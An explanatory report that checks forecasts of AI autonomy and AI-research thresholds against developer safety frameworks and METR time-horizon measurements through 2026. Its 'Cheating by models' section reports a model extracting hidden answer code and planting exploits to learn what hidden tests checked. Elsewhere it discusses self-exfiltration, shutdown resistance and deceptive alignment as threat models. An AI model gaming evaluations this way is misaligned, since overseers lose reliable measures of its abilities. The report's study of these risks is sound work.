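# Forecasts that AI models would cross autonomy and AI research thresholds, checked against METR and developer findings through 2026

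## What are the autonomy and AI research thresholds, and who decides whether a model has crossed one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models names the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when one of its models acquires them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework contains thresholds, which are capability levels that call for stated safeguards or reports when a model crosses them. A ruling is a developer's published decision that a model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it.

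Many thresholds concern weapons or cyberattacks, where the main fear is a malicious user. Others concern what a model could do largely by itself. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers in their place. AI R&D acceleration is a looser term for AI systems speeding up AI progress, whether or not people still take part.

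Forecasters have predicted when models would cross each of these thresholds. Some extended trends in the length of tasks that models can complete, some wrote scenarios such as AI 2027, some answered surveys, and company leaders made their own predictions. Checking such a forecast starts with establishing what the threshold was on the day the forecaster wrote, which is hard because developers revise their policies. Anthropic alone put nine versions of its policy into force between September 2023 and July 2026.

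The idea came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces it to 2023 and lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic (2026) describes its own first policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk, but the developers still write the thresholds themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate document to match the Californian and European rules, keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

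### Why developers watch for replication and automated research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) argued that a model that can survive and copy itself outside the company's systems would be very hard to control and might adapt as people tried to shut it down. It also warned that a model that can do AI research without people could cause what OpenAI called an intelligence explosion, in which the system improves itself, gets better at making improvements, and advances faster than people can anticipate or react to.

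Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) divides the danger from automated research according to who is in control. If people are in control, a sudden speed-up could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems have dangerous goals of their own, they could cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic also worries about fast automated progress in energy, robotics and weapons, but it tests for AI research first because current models are probably strongest there, the ability is easier to assess than in other fields, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.

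Replication and acceleration require different kinds of evidence. Testers can check whether a particular model is able to replicate by giving it some money and a cloud account in a sealed-off environment and seeing whether it gets a copy of itself running. Acceleration happens across a company or a whole field over many months. It appears, if at all, in the rate at which models improve, which also depends on computing power and headcount. This probably explains why the acceleration thresholds have needed so much rewriting.

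### How a developer reaches a ruling

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert probing or tests by an outside party. Its findings are recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the panel. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

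Who runs OpenAI's tests came into dispute in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. That team was responsible for the technical work under the 2023 framework. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. Internal experts first draft a risk report, which is due every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. After deciding, the two officers inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies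 heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger.

Anthropic must submit a report to outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether its own model is past that threshold, so the review isn't compulsory unless Anthropic declares a crossing. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review.

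Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, called the new governance section thin and said the process still depends on internal judgment.

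These decision-makers work for the company or sit on its board, except for the members of Anthropic's trust. Outside evidence about the models comes mostly from testers such as METR. METR had listed fifteen evaluation reports by September 2026, twelve of which it produced in partnership with the developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it does accept model access and tokens (the units in which developers measure use) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

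That dependence limits what METR can find out. Anyone can test a released model, but METR needs a company's invitation to test an unreleased one or to see records of how fast internal research is moving. OpenAI promises third-party testing only for deployments it decides warrant it, and then only "when available and feasible". METR has no vote when OpenAI or Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

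A "not crossed" ruling can mean that evidence shows the model is below the threshold, or only that no test has shown it to be above. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because a model can score low either when it cannot do the task or when testers fail to get it to do the task. Even so, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below a threshold when the automated scores stay under their preset marks, which is closer to the second meaning.

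In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a harder standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period allowed deployment under existing safeguards if Anthropic could make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. As models improved, that case became difficult to make. Anthropic gave an example from biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models come out before such trials end. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

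On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's automated research threshold, which is the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

A developer can also announce that it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out a "Critical" capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates that determination to August 7. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The outcome of a bet on a crossing by the end of August could have been disputed, since the model presumably had the same ability on both dates.

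### The wordings, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy had a single autonomy threshold, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which would have triggered stricter safeguards if a model reached it. The test was fairly modest, a set of placeholder tasks of the kind that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the threshold to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger the stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger as a stopgap while it learned about the threats, and that it no longer thought capabilities at that level called for the stricter standard.

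The October 2024 version also added a threshold for AI research. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, preserves the wording. A model could cross the threshold either by being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in computing power multiplied by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. On March 31, 2025, Anthropic split these into separate levels, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. People often attach these 2025 labels to the 2024 policy.

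Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, went back to one threshold. Williams and Freund compared the texts for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new threshold was a model able to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", which had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5. The policy no longer included AI R&D-4 or a separate threshold for replication, though a model's escape and independent operation was one of the pathways Anthropic analyzed in its February risk report.

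Readers then asked what exactly had to double. In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic answered that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that version, lists a second route as well: models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. Version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, keeps both routes and spells them out. "Competitive" means within a factor of five of the human cost. For the acceleration route, several conditions must hold together:

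- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

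In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g². An 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 ÷ log 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not double the rate either, because twice the input need not yield twice the progress. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, even a fourfold gain in productivity falls well short.

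In July 2026, Anthropic also decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would be without them but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall rate flat. Its reason was that a flat trend suggests more of the same rather than a runaway. This decision affects how forecasts are scored. AI 2027, for example, uses a progress multiplier, which compares progress with AI help to progress without it. That multiplier could reach the predicted value without a model crossing Anthropic's threshold.

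OpenAI began with a single category, "model autonomy", that covered both replication and research and had four levels from Low to Critical. A Medium model could chain actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a small freelance job. A High model could carry out the kind of open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement. A model was Critical if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit with minimal instruction, "self-exfiltrate" by getting its own weights out past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by discovering a twofold gain in computing efficiency.

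On April 15, 2025, OpenAI split up this category and made "AI self-improvement" a tracked category with two levels, High and Critical. High means an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The leading indicator for Critical is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained for several months.

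OpenAI made replication a "research category", which has no levels for a model to cross. It also defined replication narrowly. Without using abilities from the tracked categories, the model must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that only copied itself around the internet would not qualify, and one that spread by advanced hacking would belong under cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again.

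Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", which version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. The company derives each level by working out the main paths to such harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy and machine-learning R&D as separate domains in the first version, from May 2024. The emphasis had changed by the second version, for which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

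Version 3.0, of September 2025, gave machine-learning R&D its own set of levels, alongside misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels, according to a passage that the site AI for Less Suffering quotes. This was sensible because a model that speeds up AI research does so mostly before outsiders have access to it. Version 3.1, of April 2026, merged machine-learning R&D and misalignment into one section. It also added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained in an update to its earlier announcement. Only the first version gave autonomy its own domain.

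| In force from | Framework | Autonomy or replication | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Autonomous replication and adaptation; triggers stricter safeguards | No threshold |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI Beta | Critical: replicates and survives, or self-exfiltrates | High: open-ended ML work on production code. Critical: fully autonomous research |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0, per AGORA | Autonomy levels | Machine-learning R&D levels |
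| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0, per AGORA | Checkpoint only | Replaces an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerates scaling |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0, per AGORA | Deceptive alignment levels in place of autonomy | Machine-learning R&D levels remain |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No change | Split into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Research category, no levels | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace |
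| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Misalignment levels | Machine-learning R&D levels as a separate set |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0, per Williams and Freund | No separate threshold | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1, per *Autonomy Threat Models* | No separate threshold | Replaces the whole research staff, or doubles the rate of progress |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1, per *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* | Merged section on misalignment and research | Machine-learning R&D levels, in the merged section |
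| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | No separate threshold | As 3.1, with the doubling tied to automation and to further acceleration |

### Scoring a forecast from 2024

A hypothetical forecast might say, "A frontier model will reach the autonomy threshold by the end of 2026." If it was made in June 2024, three frameworks were in force, and the forecaster could have meant any of them.

The forecast is easiest to check against Anthropic's 2023 threshold, because tests with tasks of two to eight hours can show whether a model has crossed it. But a crossing would mean little by Anthropic's later standards, because four months after the forecast the company decided that such a model did not need stricter safeguards.

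Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, a model that can rent a server and finish a freelance job reaches Medium. A model can reach Critical through either its ability to survive on its own or its research ability, so one that finds a twofold efficiency gain with no human help qualifies even if it could not survive a day on its own. The forecast could therefore come true through research ability alone, which may not be what the forecaster had in mind. OpenAI stopped ruling on this category in April 2025, so anyone scoring the forecast would have to apply the old definition to newer test results.

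Google DeepMind's May 2024 autonomy levels are also a fair target for forecasts, but they have the same drawback because the company dropped the autonomy domain from the next version of its framework.

The later definitions are poor tests of the forecast. AI R&D-4 describes replacing a junior employee, which a model might do without being able to copy itself anywhere, and it lapsed ten months before the forecast fell due. AI R&D-5, OpenAI's self-improvement levels and Anthropic's 2026 versions mostly concern the speed or automation of research. Marking the forecast false because Anthropic has not seen the rate of progress double would hold it to a definition that nobody had written when it was made. It would also be wrong to mark the forecast correct because a model had become a good research assistant.

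The fair way to score a forecast is to use the threshold wording in force when it was made. The scoring has to rely on test results because no developer still rules on whether models meet those earlier wordings. A forecast that named neither a document nor a level may be impossible to score.

### Did the target move?

The timing supports critics of the rewordings. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 was getting harder, and two weeks later it adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which does not include AI R&D-4. As Williams and Freund point out, the change also removed Anthropic's promise to make an affirmative case, once a model crossed that level, that it had brought the risks down to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced the promise with a recommendation to the whole industry, which it does not bind itself to follow. Version 3.0 also weakened the general commitment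 by dropping language, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), that called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's main defense was that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare a crossing, since doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. That is a fair reason to change the policy, but if the motive was real, "not crossed" rulings from before February 2026 deserve less trust than they seemed to at the time. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They still expect the company to be "grading its own homework", but they warmed to the policy on balance, partly because Anthropic kept its existing protections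 and began to publish risk reports.

The treatment of replication is easier to defend on its merits, but still unsatisfying. Anthropic had always regarded its first trigger as provisional. OpenAI tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it judged that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough to qualify. Neither company removed the threshold because it had shown that models could not replicate. As a result, there were no longer rulings on replication, the subject of many of the early forecasts.

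Anthropic's AI research threshold has mostly become harder to reach. In October 2024, a model could cross it by being able to replace an entry-level researcher. By April 2026, the comparable route required replacing the entire research staff. Anthropic also changed how it measures acceleration. Version 3.0 compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024, which an outsider could at least try to estimate. Version 3.4 instead uses the progress Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has observed, which only Anthropic can fully know. The company described the April changes as clarifications, but conceded when discussing the July revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

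OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its framework also divided safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing an update at all (Fortune, 2025). Whether the thresholds are too high or too low is also disputed. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, judged the High level for autonomy too high because a model could become worrying before reaching it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* did not make that complaint about the 2025 High level for self-improvement. The 2025 framework did weaken the consequences of reaching the High level. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, whereas the 2025 version lists only security controls for High self-improvement.

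The harshest criticism concerns the Critical level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress may have already happened by the time the lagging indicator applies. That estimate depends on how long "several months" is, which OpenAI never specified. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months would bring 35 months of progress, but three months would bring only 15. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the published test results for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could reply that the leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", exists to catch the problem earlier, but that indicator has no measure attached to it either.

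The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. This threshold would give everyone a public number to debate. But it would only be a proxy for what OpenAI fears, since a model might handle two-month tasks and still not speed up a laboratory that is short of computing power.

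## How well did extrapolated task lengths predict later models?

Many forecasters have built on METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The measure appeals to forecasters partly because it has no upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts it with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Exam scores like these can't keep doubling, but the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, and forecasters can extend that trend to future dates.

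### From human working times to a time horizon

METR's measure needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, combined two existing test suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new short tasks. The shortest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. A long one is to write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight hours. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

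METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
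2. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results. After adjusting this setup on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers then look for cheating and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

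One way to write the curve is p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b), where T is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, T = H × 4^(−1/b). METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers imply a b of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

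A horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is a newcomer, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often need less time. The 50% is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

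### The forecasts

Extrapolating takes one more assumption, that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon of the starting model, t is the number of months since that model, and d is the doubling time in months. The forecast depends heavily on d, since the horizon grows about 11-fold in two years if d is seven months and 64-fold if d is four.

In March 2025, METR estimated d at about seven months, based on models released since 2019. An exponential fitted those models much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped trend because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because it is hard to estimate where an S-curve will level off from its early part. METR noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only a few models to judge from.

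By January 2026 there was more evidence for the faster pace. With a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was about four months for models released since 2024 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested the acceleration more strictly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in METR's horizons, a general capability index and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was two straight lines on the logarithmic scale, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

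A fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models to work that way. Epoch AI also warned that it could not estimate the growth rate precisely. So by spring 2026 a forecaster had good reason to prefer a doubling time well under seven months, but much less reason to choose four months over three or five.

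Ajeya Cotra published the best-documented forecast based on these trends on the blog Planned Obsolescence on January 14, 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to measure well, with a true value probably around 40 hours. Cotra started from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate because the faster trend might be real. Reaching 24 hours would require a doubling time of about 5.7 months, between those of the two trends.

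Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then Cotra was working at METR, which had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, already halfway to the forecast's year-end median. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but there was stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours on METR-style software tasks, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

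### What METR measured

The table starts from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 and applies both doubling times to the release dates of later models. The last row uses the date of METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Months after GPT-5 | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 3.6 | 3.3 hours | 4.2 hours | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
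| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 6.0 | 4.1 hours | 6.4 hours | First 14.5 hours, later about 12 (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 8.0 | 5.0 hours | 9.1 hours | At least 16 hours |
| Best public model, 20 Nov 2026 | 15.4 | 10.5 hours | 33 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The seven-month trend consistently predicted task lengths that were too short. In the spring, even the four-month trend looked slow, since it predicted nine hours and Mythos Preview reached 16 or more. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

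The extrapolation in the last row starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2.28 hours and covers the 15.4 months from the model's release to November 20, 2026. A seven-month doubling time gives 2.2 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 4.6, to 10.5 hours. A four-month doubling time gives almost 3.9 doublings and a horizon of about 33 hours. The doubling time that comes closest to METR's figure is 4.3 months, which gives 27.5 hours.

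On this evidence, forecasts that extended the recent trend did well, while those that kept the seven-month doubling time were too low by a factor of about 2.6. Cotra's January median was close. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours on December 31, within the range Cotra gave in January, and won't reach 100 hours until about June 2027. Cotra's March revision looks too high, although it was a guess at the true horizon on METR's older kind of task, which nobody has measured.

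### How much of the match is luck

The forecasters could choose from several trends. Starting from GPT-5, the three-month doubling fitted to 2025 models would have given about 81 hours for November 2026, three times too high. Since the estimates ranged from 10.5 to 81 hours, it is not very surprising that one was close to 27.

The choice of starting model matters just as much. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a forecast reaches 27 hours in November 2026 if the doubling time is 4.8 months. Starting from the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would have to be about eight months, which is slower than the original trend. Someone who started from Opus 4.6 and correctly guessed METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted about 74 hours for that month. I can reconcile these numbers only if the Opus 4.6 figure was too high, the new tasks produce lower horizons than the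 old ones, or both.

The set of tasks changed twice. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the earlier models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, although the model itself had not changed. Starting from three hours, a 4.3-month doubling time gives 36 hours for November 2026, which is no longer close to the estimated 27 hours. METR then added much longer tasks for the November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for these tasks are mostly estimates. It also repeats a press description of the new horizon as about a work week, which overstates it, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days.

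The implied doubling time also depends on which date is used for the record model. The example uses the day METR published its result, but the improvement dates from the model's release. If the model had come out on September 1, the same growth from GPT-5 would have taken 12.8 months, and the implied doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to 3.6. METR also doesn't test every model. In May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

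The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 11 times the bottom, which is about three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress at the four-month pace. The predictions of both trends in the table fall inside it. The Opus 4.6 interval is just as wide, but its lower end of 5.3 hours is above the slow trend's 4.1 hours. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than these intervals suggest, because the models attempt many of the same tasks and an error in a task's length affects them all.

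METR's doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than its horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put METR's latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

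If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical expert, so METR would have underestimated the length of the long tasks, and the true trend would be even faster.

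Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Using results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, progress sped up after the easier range, even though the harder tasks could have slowed it and made the trend a poor guide. The best models took 21 months to get from four minutes to 40, and only eight more to get from 40 minutes to three hours.

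### Too few long tasks

A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails enough of its tasks. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too much of it for the results to separate them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the Mythos figure is best read as a minimum.

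Near the ceiling, small changes to the tasks or the statistics can move an estimate by hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the first Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. The estimate later fell to about 12 hours because METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

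Cotra replies that the exact number matters less than the work the model got done. A model that can at least sometimes solve 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours is plainly better than its predecessors, whatever time horizon the curve gives. This supports the claim that models improved quickly, but it doesn't show whether a forecast of 24 hours was more accurate than one of 40.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, assuming enough good programmers could take a month off work.

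Longer tasks may also measure something different from shorter ones, because they are easier to divide. In the Planned Obsolescence post on the revised forecast, Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, whereas a project of many months nearly always breaks down into smaller pieces. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects by dividing them up, and the time horizon, measured by how long one person would need, would start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. METR already excludes work that splits trivially, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but it is much harder to decide whether a month-long project should count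 as a single task.

### Cheating by models

Models sometimes get the reward for a task without doing it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions many cases in the GPT-5 evaluation. By June 2026 this was a serious obstacle to measuring time horizons. In a time-horizon test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

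METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find cheating, and rescores the runs it catches, but no way of rescoring them is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task legitimately if the shortcut hadn't been available. Dropping the runs loses results from the tasks where the model was most likely to cheat, which may well be the hard ones. METR concluded that the measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

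Cheating is a problem for the extrapolations mainly if its rate changes from model to model, because a constant rate would distort all the time horizons similarly and leave the trend roughly intact. A rising rate could make the trend look steeper if reviewers miss more of the cheating, or flatter if they catch it and score it as failure.

### Half the time is not very reliable

The 80% horizon is closer to practical use than the 50% horizon, since few employers would give a task to someone who fails half the time. It is also far shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a bit less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold gap. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every 2.2 months and the 80% horizon about every 4.5 months. METR changed its task suite in between, which makes this comparison less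 reliable, but it suggests that some of the apparent leap in early 2026 came from occasional successes on very long tasks.

METR answers that the two trends have been very similar over the longer run, and it expects the same at higher reliability. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

Records of real work pose a harder challenge to the extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's real-world figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

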